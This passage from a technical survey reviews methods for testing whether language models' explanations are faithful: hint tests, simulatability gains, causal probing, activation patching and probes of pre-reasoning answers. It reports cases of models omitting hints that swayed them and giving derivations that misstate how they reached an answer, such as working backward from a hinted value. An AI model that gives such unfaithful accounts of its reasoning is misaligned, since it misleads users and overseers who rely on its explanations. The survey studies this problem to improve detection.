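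These averages are uncertain because each set has only 30 questions. The range for GPT-4o on the social questions is 0.24 to 0.86. Correlation is also a poor measure when no concept in a question has much effect on the answer. In the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answer, so the explanations had almost no variation to match, and the reported score of 0.45 must come largely from the other questions. The method also depends on changing one concept without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

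### Whether the hint test measures faithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. To support this, they ran the test on three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases, and then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. Many passed. For Llama 3.2 3B, for example, at least half of the failed explanations that the unlearning test could examine contained a step that affected the answer, and some also passed the filler test.

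This comparison shows that the written reasoning often contributed to the answer. The hint test may still be right, because the unlearning and filler tests do not check for omissions.

Their second argument is that a model which leaves out the hint once may mention it on another attempt. They measure this with faithful@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* explanations credits the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

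Here *n* is the number of attempts in which the model switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that credited the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 4 of 20 explanations credit the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20, faithful@4 is 0.62 and faithful@16 is over 0.99.

With the professor hint, faithful@16 reached about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with more attempts as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than truly unfaithful. But as the example shows, a model that omits the hint from 80% of its explanations can still score almost 1. A high faithful@16 shows that the model can mention the hint, which is little help to a user who reads only one explanation. For the other two types of hint, an answer in the metadata and black squares marking the answer, more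 attempts barely raised the score.

### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

The strongest evidence in Zaman and Srivastava comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. They looked at chains of thought that never mention the hint and combined each version of the question with each version of the reasoning:

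direct effect = *P*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *P*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *P*(original question, new reasoning) − *P*(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has the original question and reasoning. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning raises this probability to 0.30, the hint's direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the original question but replacing the reasoning with what the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, because the hint and the new reasoning can reinforce each other.

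With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect for black squares. A hint can therefore influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues also found this by copying such reasoning into prompts without the hint.

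This shows that the text sometimes affects the answer, so it is not always added after the model has decided. But a large indirect effect does not mean the text accurately explains why the model changed its answer, because the text still doesn't mention the professor. The effect can also be large because the new reasoning states the answer.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also describe a case that compression cannot explain. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation that reached 4 by using 0.8 as the value of a cosine. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backward from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it gave 4. The derivation omitted the hint and misstated where 0.8 came from.

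The need to compress an explanation is a weak reason for omitting a planted hint, since a model can report one in a few words, and in Anthropic's tests the explanations that omitted the hint were the longer ones. Compression is a better reason for omitting causes that the model cannot easily put into words. Zaman and Srivastava narrowed their claim in the published version of their paper, where they write that a missing hint does not by itself prove unfaithfulness, and that they do not consider all chains of thought faithful.

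A model may credit every hint and still give an unfaithful explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that a high score does not show that the explanation's other steps affected the answer, or that the explanation includes every important cause. For example, a model could report the professor's opinion each time but never mention that it is biased toward answering "no".

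## Checking whether an explanation helps predict the model

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. Researchers use this idea to test an explanation as a whole, without planting a cause that the explanation should mention. An observer, either a person or another language model, predicts the model's answers to related inputs, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation's score is the improvement in accuracy, which measures a property called simulatability.

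### Answer leakage

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, credit the test to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which described two tasks. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

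Forward simulation can be trivial if the explanation reveals the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability, so an observer can read off the output without understanding anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used four controls:

1. They explained some inputs and tested observers on others.
2. They measured accuracy first with the same examples but no explanations.
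3. They balanced the inputs on which the model was right and wrong, so that observers could not succeed by giving the correct answer every time.
4. They required a prediction for every input. If observers could skip inputs, an explanation that applied to very few of them would look better than it was.

Thirty-two students made over 2,100 predictions about models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. Only two of the five explanation methods produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points from an average of 71%, and explanations that cited a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 10 points from 63%. This evidence is modest, because chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 comparisons on average, and the study made 20. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict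 how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation.

### Gain and normalised gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate two scores:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Errors fall from 30% to 20%, so the normalised gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 33%, meaning the explanation removed a third of the errors. A normalised gain of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means no benefit, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

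Normalising accounts for how much an observer can still improve, which is at most five points for one who is already 95% accurate. It also makes the score less stable when few errors remain. For that observer, one point of accuracy changes the normalised gain by 20 percentage points.

### Self-explanations of yes-or-no predictions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions from seven datasets. Six datasets consisted of records about people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then predicted the first model's answer to a related question.

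For the six sets of records, the related questions described other cases in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level. Mayne and colleagues preferred these to artificial edits, which can produce implausible cases such as an executive on an entry-level salary. They also balanced the correct answers among the related cases. They used 7,000 pairs of questions in total.

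Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its behaviour. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows 11 of the 18 models, with results averaged over the five observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
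| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
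| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Scores rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen models, but the Gemma models' scores stopped rising after 4 billion parameters, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score in the study.

Normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

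In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

### Other causes of the gain

The observers saw the model's original answer in both conditions, so the gain cannot come from learning that answer. The result also held with different sets of observers and, for one model, with reworded prompts. But any sensible discussion of the case might have helped, even if it didn't describe the model's reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. They also excluded observers from the families involved, in case models are better at interpreting output from their own family.

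A model's own explanations did better than the replacements in every family, with normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9% compared with 28.0% to 33.2%. One example shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon, but GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed her low salary and junior position. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree, and the two models gave different predictions. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

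Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of a model's own explanations is real but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Explanations from another model, whose only information about the original was its answer, provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder does not require a model to inspect its own computation either. For example, if GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign, it will do so both when it answers and when it explains.

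An explanation may raise accuracy partly by making observers expect the model to change its answer less often, without telling them which features mattered. When the model kept its answer on the related question, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one.

### Human and model observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people with language models as observers. They used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. For each question, they created seven follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four made "pragmatic" changes, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation:

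| Change | Original question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |
| Replace a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Change a quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that it is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

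With explanations, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weaker of two model observers, and 15 points for GPT-4.1, the stronger. However, Hong and Roth let these observers decline to guess and counted each declined guess as an error. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but about 13 of those 15 points came from attempting more questions. It attempted 91.9% of questions, up from 76.8%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

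The 28 human observers had to answer every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of 5%. With 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make people much more confident but barely more accurate could do harm. Some participants abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can improve prediction without being faithful.

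### Information about the task

An explanation can also help by solving part of the follow-up question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small models pairs of questions about the same passage. Chain of thought raised an observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4 points. In one case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. The follow-up question was when the Eastern office was founded, and the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

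To measure this effect, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the improvement came from information about the task. This is a subtler form of answer leakage, and testing observers on a different question does not prevent it.

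### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

The positive results all come from short questions with a limited range of answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined surprising behaviour in open-ended tasks, mostly from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. An observer given the explanation that the misleading names caused the mistake could have predicted this improvement.

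Observers ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with two Qwen models' own explanations than with the conversation alone. Three tools that read a model's activations did not help either. They usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

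Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. Their method also selects behaviour that seems unexpected, including many mistakes, so it provides little evidence about ordinary answers. But people most need an explanation when a model does something surprising, and good average scores on routine predictions do not show that explanations will be useful in those cases.

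### True explanations with low scores

A true explanation can get a low score if it applies to only a few of the decisions being predicted. In the earlier loan example, suppose an explanation correctly states that the software refuses everyone who earns less than £40,000, and an observer must predict ten related decisions, two of them about such applicants. By guessing, the observer would get five right on average. With the explanation, the observer would get both low-income cases right and, on average, half of the other eight, for a total of six. The normalised gain is therefore only 20%.

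Evaluators can report an explanation's score on the inputs it covers alongside its score on all inputs. The first shows whether the explanation is accurate, and the second keeps a rule that almost never applies from appearing more useful than it is.

The score is also limited because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have a normalised gain of only 77.8%. Scores also depend on the observer, who may misunderstand a good explanation or predict well without one.

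### From prediction to faithfulness

High scores can be equally misleading. The explainer that Jacovi and Goldberg invented, which highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, would score highly on a simple forward simulation test even though its highlights are false by design. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets half of them right. An observer who knows the correct answers but not which questions the model got right can predict only half of its outputs. With the highlights, the observer can predict all of them by choosing the correct answer when content words are highlighted and the opposite answer when punctuation is highlighted. The normalised gain is therefore 100%.

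This explainer fails when the observer is tested on new inputs, because random highlights on one question don't help predict the model's answer to the next. But the test does not detect an explanation that names the wrong one of two related factors. If low-income applicants usually live in listed postcodes, an explanation based on postcode may predict decisions well even when the software uses only income. Tests that use related cases from real records are prone to this error because such factors tend to change together. Artificial edits can separate the factors but may create implausible cases.

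A gain is better evidence of faithfulness if the evaluator adds these controls to Hase and Bansal's four:

- Compare the explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer, and count only the difference as specific to the model.
- Use the explanation to predict other models too, to see how much of its value is information about the task.
- Report results separately for related inputs on which the model changed its answer and those on which it did not.
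- Include inputs that separate correlated factors, and inputs that change factors the explanation leaves out.

An explanation that passes all of these checks describes the model's behaviour well on the inputs tested. It may still describe the wrong computation, so a claim about the steps inside the model needs evidence from its activations.

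## Checking explanations against internal representations by causal probing

The simplest tool for checking an explanation against a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those activations. But a property that a probe can detect may not affect the model's output. Testing whether it does requires changing the property in the activations and checking whether the output changes.

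### Why reading a property is not enough

BERT, an early language model, learned by filling in missing words. In the sentence "the boy with the keys ____ the door", the correct word is "locks", not "lock". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses sentences like this because English grammar determines which noun the verb must agree with, in this case "boy" rather than "keys". Probes trained on BERT's activations at the blank could predict whether each noun was singular or plural, with 99.4% accuracy for the subject and 88.4% for the noun just before the verb. The probes' accuracy does not show which noun's information BERT uses to fill in the verb.

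A probe can also learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a complex enough probe with enough training data can memorise almost any task, whatever network it is attached to. Their extreme example is a captioning system that attaches a language model to an already trained image network. The language model counts as a probe under the usual definition, but its captions are hardly evidence that the image network represents sentences. Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, are less likely to learn the property themselves, but they miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

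A direction in a model's activations may predict an outcome well but be useless for changing it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the activations so that the model answers correctly more often, including using the weights of a probe that predicted success. Adding these directions changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One direction improved results during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These evaluations are too small to show that the model never uses information that predicts success.

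### The causal procedure

Causal probing turns the probe into a tool for intervention:

1. Train a probe to read the property from the activations at one layer.
2. Use the probe to change those activations, for example so that they represent a plural subject instead of a singular one.
3. Put the altered activations back and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the new output with the original.

If BERT now prefers "lock", its representation of the subject's number affects the verb. To check an explanation, a researcher applies the procedure both to the properties the explanation cites and to those it omits. The explanation "'locks', because the subject is singular" implies that changing the represented number of "boy" will change the verb and that changing the represented number of "keys" will not.

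Methods differ mainly in the second step. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 2), and a linear probe predicts "singular" whenever the first number is positive.

Concept removal erases the property. INLP deletes the part of the activation that the probe relies on, which gives (0, 2), then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats. RLACE looks for the smallest set of directions whose removal prevents any linear probe from detecting the property. In amnesic probing, the researcher erases a property and measures how much worse the model does its task.

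A counterfactual edit changes the property's value. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of the boundary, for example to (−3, 2). Gradient-based edits use a nonlinear probe and shift each number in the activation by at most a small limit *ε*, in whichever direction makes the probe more likely to predict "plural". Canby and colleagues tested three versions, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which other researchers had developed to fool image classifiers.

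### Measuring whether an edit worked

An edit can fail by leaving the old value partly in place or by damaging other properties. Canby and colleagues measure both failures with validation probes, which they train on separate data from that used to train the probes that guide the edits. They also balance the validation probes' training data so that the subject's grammatical number does not predict the other noun's number.

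Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property. For a counterfactual edit,

completeness = 1 − *δ*(validation probe's output, target output)

where *δ* is the total variation distance, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that runs from 0 to 1. If the target is "certainly plural" and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For removal, the target is an even split between the *k* possible values, and the formula becomes

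completeness = 1 − [*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)] × *δ*(validation probe's output, even split)

If the probe still assigns probability 0.7 to "singular" and 0.3 to "plural" after removal, the distance is 0.2 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Selectivity is how well the edit preserves properties it was not meant to change:

selectivity = 1 − *δ*(output after the edit, output before) ÷ *m*

Here *m* is the largest possible change from the starting point. Suppose the validation probe gave "keys" a 0.80 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.48 after it. The distance is 0.32 and *m* is 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.32/0.80 = 0.6.

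Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 has a reliability of (2 × 0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0, whereas the ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.5.

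### Results by method and layer

The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
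| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods ranked last in almost every layer. One possible reason is that BERT stores grammatical number in a more complicated form in its earlier layers and in a linear form near the output.

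INLP and AlterRep produce strikingly different results even though they use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because removing number creates an activation that no real sentence could produce. A sentence can be made plural ("the boys with the keys..."), but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on activations without number, and some of the low completeness may come from their errors on such activations.

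These scores affect how to interpret a result. If an attempt to remove a property leaves the output unchanged, it may not have fully removed the property. If an edit with low selectivity changes the output, the change may come from damage to some other property. Canby and colleagues measured selectivity on only one other property, the number of the second noun, so the edits could do more damage than the scores indicate.

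BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero in most settings. This is strong evidence that the edited direction controls the verb form. But the measurement covers only the last layer, whose activations go straight to the component that picks the word, so it provides little evidence about how BERT computed the subject's number in earlier layers. BERT is also much smaller than current models and does not write explanations, so the methods may rank differently in a model that does.

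### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a representation without a probe by copying activations from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
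3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If patching a component changes the model's output, the component carries information about the landmark's location. If the output does not change, the component may be irrelevant, or a backup component may have taken over. Patching is the interchange intervention described earlier, which tests whether part of a network behaves like a variable in a proposed algorithm. It needs pairs of inputs that differ in the right way, whereas causal probing needs only labelled examples.

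A component usually encodes many properties at once, so researchers often swap its activations along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that direction by training it so that the swap makes the model behave as the proposed algorithm requires.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can produce exactly the right output without touching the representation the model uses. In their smallest example, a network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

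output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through the third number. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the input is 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third number gives 5, the correct output for input 5. Swapping along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally also gives 5. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the first two numbers, which produces (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the first two numbers store *x*.

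Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", and earlier research had found that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the preference disappeared, and a larger fall means the model favoured the wrong name.

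| Place in layer 8 | Whole state swapped | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (one component of the layer) | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream (the activations passed from layer to layer) | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction cut that preference by nearly half. Most of the one-direction effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers, as we would expect if the swap had activated a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same check, so the direction there is a much better candidate for the representation GPT-2 uses.

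Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is somewhat convincing for the three-number network. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one if the network's activations are described with rotated axes. The objection is less convincing for the MLP, because the whole component made no useful contribution.

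Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that to a first approximation the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If swapping the whole state moves the output by 4 and swapping only the part along one learned direction moves it by 12, the rest of the state must move it by about −8. A large effect therefore does not mean that the direction isolates the concept.

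They also trace most of the excess to how DAS is trained. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally cancel. On film reviews, patching a direction learned this way moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole state, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. Researchers who patch a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of swapping the whole state.

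### Maps that fit any algorithm

A second objection is that researchers can choose where an algorithm's variables sit in the network. If the functions used to match the variables to the network are complex enough, they can fit any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that restricting these functions to linear ones leaves a dilemma, because a network may store some variables nonlinearly and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better fit.

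The BERT results suggest that this dilemma arises in practice. If nonlinear edits work better in the early layers, a linear search there could miss a variable that the model uses, while a more flexible search could find one that it doesn't use. Random networks are a useful control, because a matching function that does equally well on an untrained network must itself be computing the variable.

### A model's account of its own addition

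Barez and colleagues describe the best-known comparison of a self-explanation with internal evidence, in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Lindsey's team found features inside the model that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate. Asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the 1, and did not mention anything like a lookup table.

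The evidence comes from an attribution graph, a map of how internal features influence one another on a single prompt. According to *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, the graph traces a "replacement model", in which more readable features stand in for parts of the original, so it can be wrong wherever the two models compute differently. These graphs also leave out how the model's attention layers decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to cover attention, and report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this confirmed some of the original study's hypotheses that could not be validated at the time.

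The graph is good evidence that the lookup features contributed to the answer, but weaker evidence that the model did no carrying, because carrying may have happened in a part of the model that the graph does not cover. A stronger test would be to change the supposed lookup features in the original model and check whether the sum changes as predicted.

Barez and colleagues classify such cases as omissions and call the explanations "lossy, not false". But if the model never carried a digit, its explanation is false, because it describes a procedure the model did not use. This single worked example shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not how often models do so.

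### Answers that form before the reasoning

If a chain of thought produces the answer, the answer should not already be settled when the chain begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for questions that ended in "yes" and in "no", and used the difference between the averages as a probe:

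*w* = (average activations before "yes") − (average activations before "no")

The table gives the probes' average AUC on new questions (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
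| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does this follow from the clues? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, probes could read the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and reasoning barely improved the answers. Answers to the logic puzzles were harder to read in advance, as one would expect if the models worked them out in the text. But the benefit of reasoning was only loosely related to how well the probes could read the answers in advance. Reasoning improved the sport answers about as much as the logic answers, although the probes read the sport answers far better.

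To find out whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *w*

A positive *α* pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They steered the models toward the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly, and compared the results with pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. The probe's direction always changed more answers. The unrelated directions also changed some, levelling off at around 50% of answers, the rate expected from a model that is guessing.

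The steered reasoning went wrong in different ways. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi, but when steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Another model repeated the clue that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the second, the model must have reached its answer without using the written reasoning.

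That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly made the model more likely to write "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching it off before the answer. Strong steering may also have damaged the models' reasoning. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model judged that 108 contained false statements and also drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

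Other results suggest that the early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading argument, between 52% and 78% of answers about anachronisms changed. The models did not need the reasoning to reach those answers, but its content still affected what they answered.

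There is therefore good evidence that these models represent a likely answer in advance, and fair evidence that this representation can influence the outcome. The evidence about what happens without steering is weak, since a model can start with the right answer and still derive it properly. The results may not apply to reasoning models. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there.

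### Removing concepts shared with the reasoning

A test from September 2026 asks whether a model's direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after it has reasoned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. The test has four steps:

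1. Have the model answer a question directly, and record the features that are active at the answer.
2. Have it answer again after writing its reasoning, and record the features at the same point.
3. Find the features active in both runs.
4. Subtract these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

Δ*p* = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

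If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.25, Δ*p* is 0.55. Wang and colleagues read a high Δ*p* as evidence of faithfulness and a value near zero as a sign that the reasoning may be a rationalisation. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer both times.

They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Removing the shared features usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none, even when the two edits were equally large. The effect depended heavily on the layer: it was usually greatest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers. The same model could therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on which single layer was tested.

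Overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to which features had a causal effect. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median on each measure, so half of all cases had a high Δ*p*. Among cases with high overlap, 54% did.

These controls show convincingly that the shared features support the answer, but it is much less clear whether they show that the reasoning is faithful. Both runs concern the same question and end in the same answer, so they would share many features even if the written argument described the model's decision poorly. Wang and colleagues checked that the shared features do not simply encode the chosen answer, but features for the topic or for weighing the options could appear in both runs regardless of the text's content. The test does not compare the content of the reasoning with the features. When Wang and colleagues made that comparison for a few examples, some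 features that mattered were missing from the text, and parts of the text did not match any of the most active features.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run with reasoning into a run without it. This made the right answers to school maths problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They conclude that chain of thought makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful. However, the result shows only that reasoning leaves useful information in the activations, and a misleading chain could do that too. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of run, so corresponding features may not represent the same thing. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using one autoencoder for both.

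## Writing explanations as programs and checking them with code analysis

Most users of commercial models cannot see the models' activations. If a model writes its explanation as a program, however, anyone who can run code can check whether the program produces the answer and which lines the answer depends on.

### Letting a program compute the answer

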